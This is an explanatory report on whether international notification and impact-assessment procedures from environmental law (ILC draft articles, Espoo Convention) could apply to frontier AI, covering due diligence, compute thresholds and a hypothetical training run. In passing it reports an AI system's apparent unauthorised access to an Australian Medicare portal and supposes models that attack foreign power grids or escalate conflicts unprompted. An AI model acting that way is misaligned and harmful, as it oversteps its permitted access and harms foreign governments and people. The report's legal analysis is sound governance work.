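# Proposals for international notification and impact assessment of frontier AI training and deployment

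## What prior assessment, notification and consultation require

Proposals for international notification and impact assessment of frontier AI would require a state to study the harm a model might do abroad, notify the states that might be harmed, and hear their response before letting a developer under its authority train or release the model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that people build on them. Environmental law has used the same procedure for decades for projects such as power stations, dams and smelters. No draft treaty appears to apply the whole procedure to AI, and most proposals take up one part of it, such as assessment or notification.

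The fullest statement of the procedure is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists tasked with codifying and developing international law. The nineteen articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) by Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject. The Commission's web page on the topic, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no resulting treaty when it was last updated in 2015.

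The Espoo Convention, adopted in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, sets binding rules on the same pattern. Its current text is the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The Convention had 45 parties in September 2019, including the European Union, according to a short guide of the same title by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). The guide also says that general international law requires every state, including those outside the Convention, to assess cross-border impacts. *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) reads the International Court of Justice's 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment as treating notice as part of the customary duty of prevention. It is less clear whether that custom applies to private AI developers.

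### The steps in order

The two texts contain nearly the same steps but order them differently. Under the draft articles, the state of origin (the state with jurisdiction or control over the activity) assesses the risk and then notifies the affected state (the state likely to suffer the harm). Under the Convention, the state of origin notifies the affected state early and completes the assessment with its participation.

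| Step | 2001 draft articles | Espoo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the activity | Articles 1 to 3 | Article 2(5), appendices I and III |
| Assess the risk | Articles 6 and 7 | Articles 2(3) and 4, appendix II |
| Notify | Article 8(1) | Article 3(1) and (2) |
| Wait for a reply | Article 8(2): six months at most | Article 3(2) and (3): a "reasonable time" stated in the notice |
| Consult | Articles 9 and 10 | Article 5 |
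| Decide | Articles 6 and 9(3) | Article 6 |
| Monitor | Article 12 | Article 7, appendix V |
| Warn in an emergency | Articles 16 and 17 | No separate article |

Screening determines whether the procedure starts. The draft articles screen with a general test, which covers lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state through their physical consequences. Risk combines probability with magnitude, so the test includes activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. An activity can meet the test even if its operator thought it safe, as long as a properly informed observer would have seen the danger. The International Law Commission considered adding a list of covered activities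 but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list outdated and partly because risk depends so much on how and where an activity takes place.

Appendix I of the Espoo Convention lists 22 kinds of activity, many with a size threshold, such as thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, airports with a basic runway of at least 2,100 metres, and poultry farms with more than 85,000 places for broilers. A listed activity is covered only if it is also likely to cause a significant adverse impact across a border. Parties can agree to treat an unlisted activity as listed after considering its size, location and effects. No entry resembles a training run, though a data centre's own power station might qualify because of its heat output. The Convention also excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature", which could matter more for AI than the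 contents of the list. An AI agreement that copied this definition might exclude a model whose dangers fell on every country alike.

The next step is assessment. Article 6 of the draft articles obliges the state of origin to require prior authorisation for any activity that passes the screen, and article 7 obliges it to base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. According to the commentary, the operator is expected to carry out the assessment under state guidelines. An authority designated by the state then evaluates it, and the state is responsible for that authority's conclusions. The draft articles leave the assessment's contents to national law, while the Convention sets a minimum of nine items, including reasonable alternatives to the project (among them not going ahead), the methods and assumptions behind the predictions, and the gaps in knowledge the assessors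 found.

The Convention defines a proposed activity as one that needs a decision from a competent authority under national procedure. A government that does not license training runs makes no such decision, so a treaty that used the Convention's wording would not apply to training runs there. The draft articles avoid this problem by requiring the state to create the authorisation.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the states likely to suffer it. Under article 8, it must also send them the assessment and the technical information behind it, which the International Law Commission reads to include the state's own analysis as well as the raw data. The duty covers both public and private projects. Notice normally goes through diplomatic channels, and a state that discovers only later that another country is at risk must notify it then. The Convention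 requires notice as early as possible, and no later than when the state informs its own public. The notice must describe the activity, the kind of decision the state may take, and the time for a reply. The Convention's parties adopted a standard format for notices in 1998, according to the United Nations. Both texts let a state withhold some secrets.

Article 8(2) then imposes a standstill, a period in which the activity may not proceed while others respond. The state of origin may not decide on authorisation until the affected state has replied, "within a period not exceeding six months", and an earlier reply ends the standstill. The Convention sets no fixed period and lets the state of origin name a reasonable time for the reply. If the other state declines to take part or does not reply, most of the remaining procedure no longer applies.

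Any state concerned can then ask for consultations. The parties agree at the outset how long these should last, and neither text sets a maximum. They look for preventive measures that both sides can accept, and article 10 lists factors to weigh: the degree of risk, the value of the activity to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, whether the operator could do the work elsewhere or by other means, and the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home. Under the last factor, the state of origin can fairly object if a neighbour demands safeguards it does not impose on its own industry.

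The duties continue after the decision. The underlying obligation is due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A state that does so has complied even if harm occurs anyway, but issuing a permit does not end the obligation. While the activity lasts, the states concerned must exchange information relevant to prevention, and the commentary suggests using an international organisation when the information might affect many states. The Convention adds an optional post-project analysis, in which the parties compare the original predictions with what happened.

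Emergency duties differ in kind from prior notification, which reaches a neighbour while the state of origin can still change the plan. Article 16 requires contingency plans, and article 17 requires the state of origin to warn others without delay once an emergency arises, so that they can prepare for harm that is already under way or close. The treaty on early notification that states concluded after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which Pemmaraju recalls, also deals with emergency warnings.

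### A hearing without a veto

If consultations fail, Article 9(3) still allows the state of origin to authorise the activity, provided that it takes the affected state's interests into account. The International Law Commission explains that requiring agreement would give the affected state a veto over lawful activities that normally matter to another country's economy, and that the affected state might negotiate in bad faith to block them. The Convention also allows the state of origin to proceed without agreement, but requires it to send the affected state its final decision and the reasons for it. IAIA likewise tells governments that affected parties have no right of veto.

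Prior assessment, notification and consultation give the affected state information, time, and a hearing in good faith. It can use the warning to prepare its own defences, and a government that must explain its project to a neighbour may find some risks awkward to justify. But these requirements do not allow the affected state to stop a project outright.

A state that might be affected has somewhat more leverage if nobody notified it. Under article 11 of the draft articles, a state with reasonable grounds for concern can send a documented request for notice. If the state of origin refuses, it must document its reasons and enter consultations on request. During consultations, the other state can ask it to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Under the Espoo Convention, a disagreement about the likelihood of harm from a listed activity goes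 to a commission of three experts, who normally give an advisory opinion within two months. The draft articles also provide for a fact-finding commission if the parties cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute. This period is separate from the six months for a reply, and the commission's findings are not binding either.

### Which moment is the activity?

A dam has an obvious moment for the procedure, the decision to build it. An AI model has several candidates.

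Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model it has not released. Staff may have the model write software or help with research, and outsiders may not know that it exists. In a release through an interface, customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface while the parameters stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add restrictions or withdraw the model. An open-weight release publishes the parameters. Anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

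Any of these could be the "activity" under the draft articles, and a later one could be a "major change" to an activity the state has already authorised, which needs its own authorisation under article 6. The commentary's examples of major change include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing plant. The International Law Commission did not have software in mind, so treating the publication of a model's parameters as a major change is an analogy, though not a strained one. Under the commentary, the articles also begin to apply when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous, or when later science reveals a weakness in existing structures. A model in which testers find a dangerous ability months after release would be a close parallel.

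In a hypothetical case, a developer based in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B. It uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, and gets 40% of that capacity in practice. Together, the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and uses roughly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The developer releases the model 60 days later, on day 150.

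If the activity is the training run, notice must go out before day 0, when there is no model to test and the assessment can only be a forecast. If the activity is the release, assessors can test a finished model, but the developer has already spent the money and its staff may have been using the model for weeks. The activity's location is also hard to settle. When two states have competing claims to jurisdiction, the commentary gives priority to the state with territorial jurisdiction, which suggests state B for the training, but the developer decides on release from its offices in state A. Under the commentary, if both states have jurisdiction, each should comply, and they should act jointly when appropriate.

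Existing proposals for AI fall into three families, which differ mainly in whom the notice is meant to serve. In environmental-style proposals, it serves the state that might suffer harm. The nearest published argument, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), holds that a state must address threats to life abroad that arise from AI development on its territory, but it derives this duty from the right to life, not from the notice procedure. Registration proposals would route notices through an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects national regulators to require risk assessments and preapproval for frontier training runs, and explores an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor the national systems. Arms-control-style notices would pass directly between rivals, to make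 each side less likely to misread the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) doubts that the time has come for agreed limits and recommends confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice that reduces risk through transparency and cooperation. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records an earlier workshop on such measures, including crisis hotlines, held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research centre. Rivals will also want to check what they are told, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that states may have to disclose where their data centres are.

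## Whether states already owe these duties for private AI developers

No treaty in force appears to oblige a government to notify other countries before a private company trains or releases an AI model. Anyone who argues that governments owe this duty already has to rely mainly on customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*. The argument has four premises:

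1. Frontier AI carries a foreseeable risk of significant harm in other countries.
2. The state of origin has jurisdiction over the developer.
3. The state of origin must therefore use due diligence to prevent the harm, which means regulating the developer.
4. Assessing the risk and notifying the states it threatens are part of that diligence.

If all four premises are true, the United States and China already have a duty to give notice of what their AI companies do, and a treaty would only settle the details. The premise about jurisdiction is fairly secure. Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence covers AI at all, and even those who think it does have trouble showing that it requires advance notice.

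### Can a government foresee the harm?

According to the International Law Commission, the draft articles make a state answer for an activity's consequences only if it knew, or should have known, that the activity carried a risk of significant harm. But the state has a continuing duty to find out which activities are risky, so a government cannot protect itself by never studying its AI industry.

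Some harms from AI are much easier to foresee than others. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives several examples. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. A medical chatbot that a Southeast Asian company builds on an American open model might give patients wrong advice. The most severe examples are cyberattacks and military systems that start or escalate a conflict on their own. False statements by chatbots are now foreseeable, but damage to one man's reputation is unlikely to count as significant harm to Australia. A war would easily count, but there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its probability.

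*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the Hong Kong law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, relies on expert opinion for the most extreme harms. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that informed people take the danger seriously, but not that they think such a catastrophe is likely. The three professors accept that scientists have no consensus on the probability, but argue that a risk above zero is enough when the possible loss is human extinction.

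The draft articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm but put no figure on "low". A government that thinks extinction scenarios are speculation could object that nearly every new technology carries some risk above zero, and that the probability of extinction is too small to count as "low".

The usual reply is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. The International Law Commission accepts a version of this principle. A state may have to act out of "abundant caution" before the science is settled, and it owes more care when the activity is more dangerous. The principle supports assessment more strongly than restrictions, because a government that does not know how dangerous a model is has a good reason to find out, and a study costs its industry far less than a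 ban.

Tran argues that nobody can yet estimate either the probability or the severity of many AI harms, and that some will appear only once people are using a system. If so, a government may foresee that something could go wrong without being able to say what, or in which country. That would justify watching the industry closely, but it gives a foreign ministry very little to put in a notice.

### Are the consequences physical?

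The draft articles also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, an accidental explosion is a consequence of the storage because the risk comes from the stored materials. Wartime use is not, because storing weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in a war.

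The example is hard to apply to AI. The main worries about frontier models do not concern the physical effects of data centres, such as heat. If a terrorist uses a model to help design a pathogen, the harm is physical, but it depends on another person's decision, as it does when someone fires a stored weapon. A model that disabled a foreign power grid without anyone telling it to would be closer to the explosion. Even then, the state of origin could argue that software has no explosive properties and that the damage came from the grid's own weaknesses. Copying records from a foreign server might have no physical effect. Political disinformation and job losses almost certainly fall outside the draft articles. As written, the articles therefore fit accidents better than misuse, and on a strict reading they might fit neither.

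One can reply that the limit only defines the scope of a single text and does not show that states are free to let other kinds of harm cross their borders. In a debate about migration, a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that people are entitled to the same protection as the environment, so states must take care not to injure individuals wherever they are. Denmark's official position on cyber operations describes due diligence as covering potentially significant harm to the "legally protected interests" of another state, without mentioning physical consequences.

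The detailed procedure is in the draft articles, which are limited to physical consequences. An advocate who avoids that limit by relying on a broader duty has to show separately that the broader duty comes with a similar procedure.

### Authority over a private company

A state has legal authority over companies on its territory, including privately owned ones. In the example run, state A can regulate the developer and its decision to release the model, and state B can regulate the data centre. The International Law Commission says that a state need not help run a private activity, but must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it.

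Under the reasoning of an 1872 arbitration between the United States and Britain, a government could not excuse itself by pointing out that its legislature had never passed a law giving it power over AI developers. The United States complained that Britain had allowed Confederate warships, including the *Alabama*, to leave its shipyards during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their own domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

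The precedent is weaker than it looks. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, points out that the case rested on a treaty between the two countries and that states never generally accepted the tribunal's account of due diligence. But the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary supports a similar conclusion without relying on the case. The Commission describes the expected care as that of "a good Government", with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. It expects more of rich states than of poor ones and requires every state to keep up with technological change, so the United States and China would both have to meet a high standard.

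If a developer harms another country, its home state is responsible only for its own failure to take reasonable steps, and only if the state had a duty to take them. The developer's acts do not count as the state's own just because the state has jurisdiction over the company.

### One general duty or many specific ones

Lawyers disagree most about whether states have a duty of due diligence. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three views of due diligence: it may be a principle of international law, an obligation in its own right, or a standard of conduct attached to some other obligation. On the last view, a state owes diligence only where a specific rule already requires it to prevent something. Environmental law has such a rule, but nobody has yet shown that one exists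 for AI.

Much of the dispute is about *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Forty-four sailors had died when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held Albania responsible, citing, among other things, every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states. Supporters of a general duty treat this sentence as a rule for any harmful activity. Kenny reads it more narrowly, arguing that Albania's duty came from the right of ships to pass through coastal waters and that the Court has looked for a specific rule in every later case too. When Bosnia sued Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide, the Court warned in 2007 that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another.

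*A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, raises the same objection and extends it to AI. It points out that a general duty would also cover bank failures, infectious diseases and journalism that harmed other states' rights. A state that neglected the duty could face countermeasures, which are retaliatory acts that would otherwise be unlawful. As a warning about how far the duty would reach, the post asks whether the United States would have to prevent ChatGPT or OpenAI's voice-cloning tool from harming the rights of other states. A supporter of AI notification could answer yes, but would then have to accept the duty for banks and newspapers too, or explain why AI is different.

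Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, try to avoid that choice. They argue that states do not need a single rule on cyber diligence because a "patchwork" of existing duties already protects other states. These include the *Corfu Channel* obligation and the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activities. Applied to AI, this approach would let the duty vary with the harm, so a state might owe more for a model that attacks foreign networks than for one that misinforms foreign voters. According to a reply on EJIL: Talk!, the patchwork is in effect the general duty again, because its two main duties would still apply to every kind of activity.

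Governments have mostly taken positions on such a duty in the debate over cyber operations, the closest thing to state practice on AI. Denmark says states must take "all reasonable measures" against significant harm to others. According to EJIL: Talk!, about a dozen other states, most of them European, have made statements supporting a binding duty in cyberspace, as has the African Union, which has 55 members. The United States, which has the most prominent AI companies, said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice or *opinio juris* to support a general obligation, on which the argument for existing AI duties depends. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also doubted that a general obligation exists.

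UN reports do not settle whether states already owe these duties for private AI developers. Government experts from 25 states agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but they called this a voluntary norm. According to UNIDIR, their 2021 report also said that a state need not monitor all network activity in its territory.

The law could become clearer. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the work. The Commission's project page, *Due diligence in international law*, still described the outcome as "work in progress" in May 2026. In a lecture, Ridings asked whether the International Court of Justice had "opened the door" to a general customary duty not to harm other states, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to other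 duties. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, said that environmental law offers the most developed practice, but that copying its version of due diligence into general law could distort the concept. He thought it too early to decide what kind of rule due diligence is. Until the Commission or a court decides, a foreign ministry that claims an existing legal right to notice of a training run can expect a refusal that is at least legally defensible.

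### From regulating to notifying

Even if due diligence obliges a government to regulate its AI developers, whether it must also notify other countries is a separate question. The government could license training runs, inspect laboratories and require safety tests without telling other countries anything.

Kenny identifies two customary rules in environmental law. States must take appropriate measures to prevent pollution and other environmental harm across borders. They must also cooperate over such risks through notification, consultation, negotiation and, where appropriate, impact assessment. Notification belongs to the duty to cooperate, so extending only the duty of prevention to AI would require states to regulate it but not to notify other states. Oyarzábal suggests treating the rule against harming other states as the broad foundation, and the prevention principle, with its impact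 assessment, as the form that rule takes in environmental law. On that view, impact assessment would not automatically apply to AI either.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching warships. The mines were already in the water, and Albania knew about them. A government would be in a similar position if it learned that a model was breaking into hospital computer systems abroad, but not if a domestic developer planned to start training a model in three months, because that model does not exist yet and may turn out to be harmless. Existing law therefore gives more support to a duty to warn of a known danger than to a duty to give notice before a training run.

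*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, avoids some of these problems by starting from human rights. It treats precaution as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life. States already have positive obligations under that right, meaning that they must protect people as well as refrain from killing them. The paper concludes that states must "proactively take regulatory action" to reduce the risk of extinction. This argument does not rely on the draft articles, so their limit to physical consequences does not affect it. However, it depends on courts accepting precaution as a general principle, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal contours.

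They derive a duty to regulate. They present international cooperation as part of the precautionary case, but a duty to notify would need a further step, because the right to life belongs to people and a state might protect people abroad through strict rules at home. One would have to show that people abroad are less safe when their own government knows nothing. This is plausible for a model that can find weaknesses in software, since a warned government can repair its systems first, but less plausible for a danger against which the other government could do nothing.

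Tran argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation for it. She looks for models in nuclear liability, vaccine injury schemes, financial risk and environmental law. The options include strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and funds that pool the cost among many contributors. She calls her paper diagnostic and does not propose a particular institution, partly because rivalry over AI makes agreement on binding liability unlikely. Compensation would fill a gap, because a state that takes reasonable care meets its duty of diligence even if people abroad are badly hurt. But it cannot replace notice because, as the International Law Commission observes, money often cannot restore what people had before the accident.

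### What governments can learn from companies

A state can pass on only what it knows, and developers are the first to know most of what matters about a frontier model. If a state owes diligence only once it knows of a danger, a government that never questions its companies may owe less than one that does, which would give governments a reason not to ask.

Several authorities try to close this loophole. Ireland considers that the knowledge condition can be met if a state "ought to have been aware" of the harm. Oyarzábal wants the International Law Commission to examine this standard further, and notes that greater technological capability raises the level of knowledge expected of a state. Under the 2001 commentary, the requirement of prior authorisation obliges a state to ascertain whether risky activities are taking place on its territory. In *Corfu Channel*, however, the court held that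 a danger's presence on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. The dispute about due diligence therefore includes how much a government must ask its companies.

The US government currently has few ways to compel AI developers to provide information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The example run, at 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would exceed that threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order, and no federal statute specific to frontier AI appears to have replaced the reporting requirement. California and New York have passed their own laws, but a report to a state agency does not automatically reach the diplomats who would have to notify another country.

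The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, does not fill the gap. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help a company learn more about its own models, but none of them involves reporting to the government. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke its promise by not disclosing a danger would not be breaking the law.

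China has binding rules, but they serve a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people have had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The accompanying tests deal largely with the content a model produces. Chinese officials may therefore know more than their American counterparts about a chatbot that is being released to the public. But the rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so those companies need not disclose a training run or a model that only their staff use. The rules also give other governments no right to see these filings.

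Governments could also collect information from cloud providers. Luo's 2026 proposal, *From Compute to Coercion*, treats these companies as a point of control because they can identify their customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. A state would exercise due diligence by requiring providers to report defined high-risk activity and, in some cases, to suspend a customer. How much it required would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the provider knew, and how much control the provider had over the infrastructure and the customer. Luo does not claim that international law binds the providers themselves.

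In the example run, this would help state B more than state A. A cloud provider in state B would almost certainly notice a customer using 100,000 chips for 90 days, and could report the customer's name before the training ended. The provider would not know what the finished model could do or that the developer planned to release it on day 150, so state A would have to get that information from the developer. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to report on it, so the government would again depend on the developer's own account.

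### The Medicare portal case

A case from 2026 shows that a company can know about an incident before the government affected by it does. In August, OpenAI discovered that an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery, depending on when in August OpenAI made it.

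Who owed notice to whom depends partly on where the system responsible was running. If it was an OpenAI system on servers in the United States, the United States was the state of origin. Servers in a third country would give that country duties too. On the simpler assumption, there are four notices to consider:

| Possible notice | Legal basis | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia, before the access | Prior notification, if the duty covers AI | Nobody could give advance notice of an access that nobody had planned |
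| OpenAI to the United States | American domestic law | No general federal duty to report for frontier AI |
| OpenAI to Australia | Australian law or a contract | The draft articles concern only what states should do, not companies |
| United States to Australia, after the access | A duty to warn of a known danger, if it covers AI | Depends on when Washington knew or should have known |

OpenAI's delay does not in itself put the United States in breach of international law, because a private company's acts are not automatically those of its government. If OpenAI told nobody in Washington before 10 September, American officials had no actual knowledge to pass on. Why OpenAI took until August to find the access, and why Canberra then waited at least ten more days, are fair questions about the company's conduct.

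Australia could still argue that the United States should have known. It could say that a country with so many leading AI developers ought to require them to report when their systems enter foreign government networks, and that the lack of a reporting law is itself a failure of diligence. The *Alabama* tribunal might have been sympathetic. The United States would answer that it has never accepted such a general duty, and that even the voluntary UN norm does not ask a state to monitor all activity on its networks. It could add that viewing records on a portal has no physical consequences. Australia would also have to show that the harm was significant, which would depend on what the system accessed or changed.

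Australia's legal position would complicate the claim. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an online guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Australia among the states that endorse cyber due diligence. But EJIL: Talk! places Australia's 2020 statement among those that use non-mandatory language. If Australia has treated the rule as voluntary, it would have little basis for accusing the United States of breaking it.

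An earlier notice about the model would not have helped much either. When OpenAI trained or deployed the model, nobody had particular reason to identify Australia as an affected state or Medicare as the system at risk. A law requiring companies to report such incidents on discovery, together with a duty on their government to pass the report on at once, could have saved Canberra up to 40 of the 84 days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the rest.

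## Training compute as the trigger for notice

A treaty that required advance notice would have to say which training runs it covered. Most proposals impose duties once a run passes a set amount of training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that chips perform to produce a model. The size limits in the Espoo Convention's list follow the same principle, since size is a rough guide to possible harm and an official can find it in the plans.

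The main attraction of a compute trigger is that it can apply before training starts. A developer has to secure its chips by then and can estimate the compute from them, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Large runs also need large facilities. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 of them in July 2024. Training with 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million by the estimate the study cites, which keeps most universities and small companies out of scope.

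Compute also predicts a model's general ability fairly well. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. A neighbouring state notified of a very large run could infer that the model would probably be more capable than earlier ones, but not whether it could attack a power grid.

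### Calculating the compute of a planned run

The usual formula multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. An H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in a common number format, and large runs usually last two to four months, so the example run is realistic for 2025.

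At 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the example run passes 10^25 FLOP after 2.9 days and 10^26 after 29 days, and reaches its total of 3.1 × 10^26 on day 90. If the developer had to give notice within two weeks of passing 10^26, the notice could arrive as late as day 43, almost halfway through training. Advance notice therefore has to be based on planned compute. Erben and colleagues think that a developer knows this figure with confidence once it commits chips to the final run, between a few days and four weeks before the start. Rougher estimates exist months earlier.

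The example run would total 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^26 at 60%, so a forecasting error within that range would not change whether it exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Errors matter when the planned total is close to the threshold. A developer that planned 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then decided to train for another fortnight could cross it without having given notice, so a treaty would need a duty to notify when the plan changes.

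Another way to estimate compute is from the model's design, by multiplying the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that the model processes) and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the hardware figure and the design figure, which would give a regulator a simple way to spot an implausible declaration.

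### Which number, and what it triggers

The lowest thresholds are in a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans. Existing laws set higher thresholds and require less.

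| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Time to reach it on the example run's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored training | 10^22 | Report to an international body before the run, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors | 4 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Ban | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, any training run | 10^24 | Ban | 7 hours |
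| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission and extra safety duties | 2.9 days |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | 29 days |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | 29 days |

Only the MIRI draft would require states to report training runs to an international body. The others put duties on companies under domestic or EU law. The US order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. The example cluster peaks at exactly 10^20, so one more chip would have put it over the threshold.

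The thresholds differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues set their ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, and left a margin for better algorithms. Their ban would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists thresholds from several international proposals, which vary similarly. Bans start between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and licensing or monitoring starts between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP.

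A notification treaty could set a low threshold because giving notice burdens a developer much less than a ban does, but somebody has to read the notices. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models. The higher threshold would also suit a foreign ministry, which will have fewer AI specialists than the European Commission.

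Two rules with the same compute threshold can cover different training runs because there is no agreed way to count compute. Most published estimates include only the last full run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU's count also includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of most synthetic data, as well as experiments that the developer discards. A treaty would have to define what counts, or a developer could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

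### How efficiency moves the line

Developers keep reaching the same ability with less compute by using better algorithms and data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years, which is 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. After that time, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26, and a treaty with its threshold at 10^26 would not require notice of the new training run.

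| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to a tenfold saving | Years until the example run's ability needs less than 10^26 FLOP | Years until it needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 times | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

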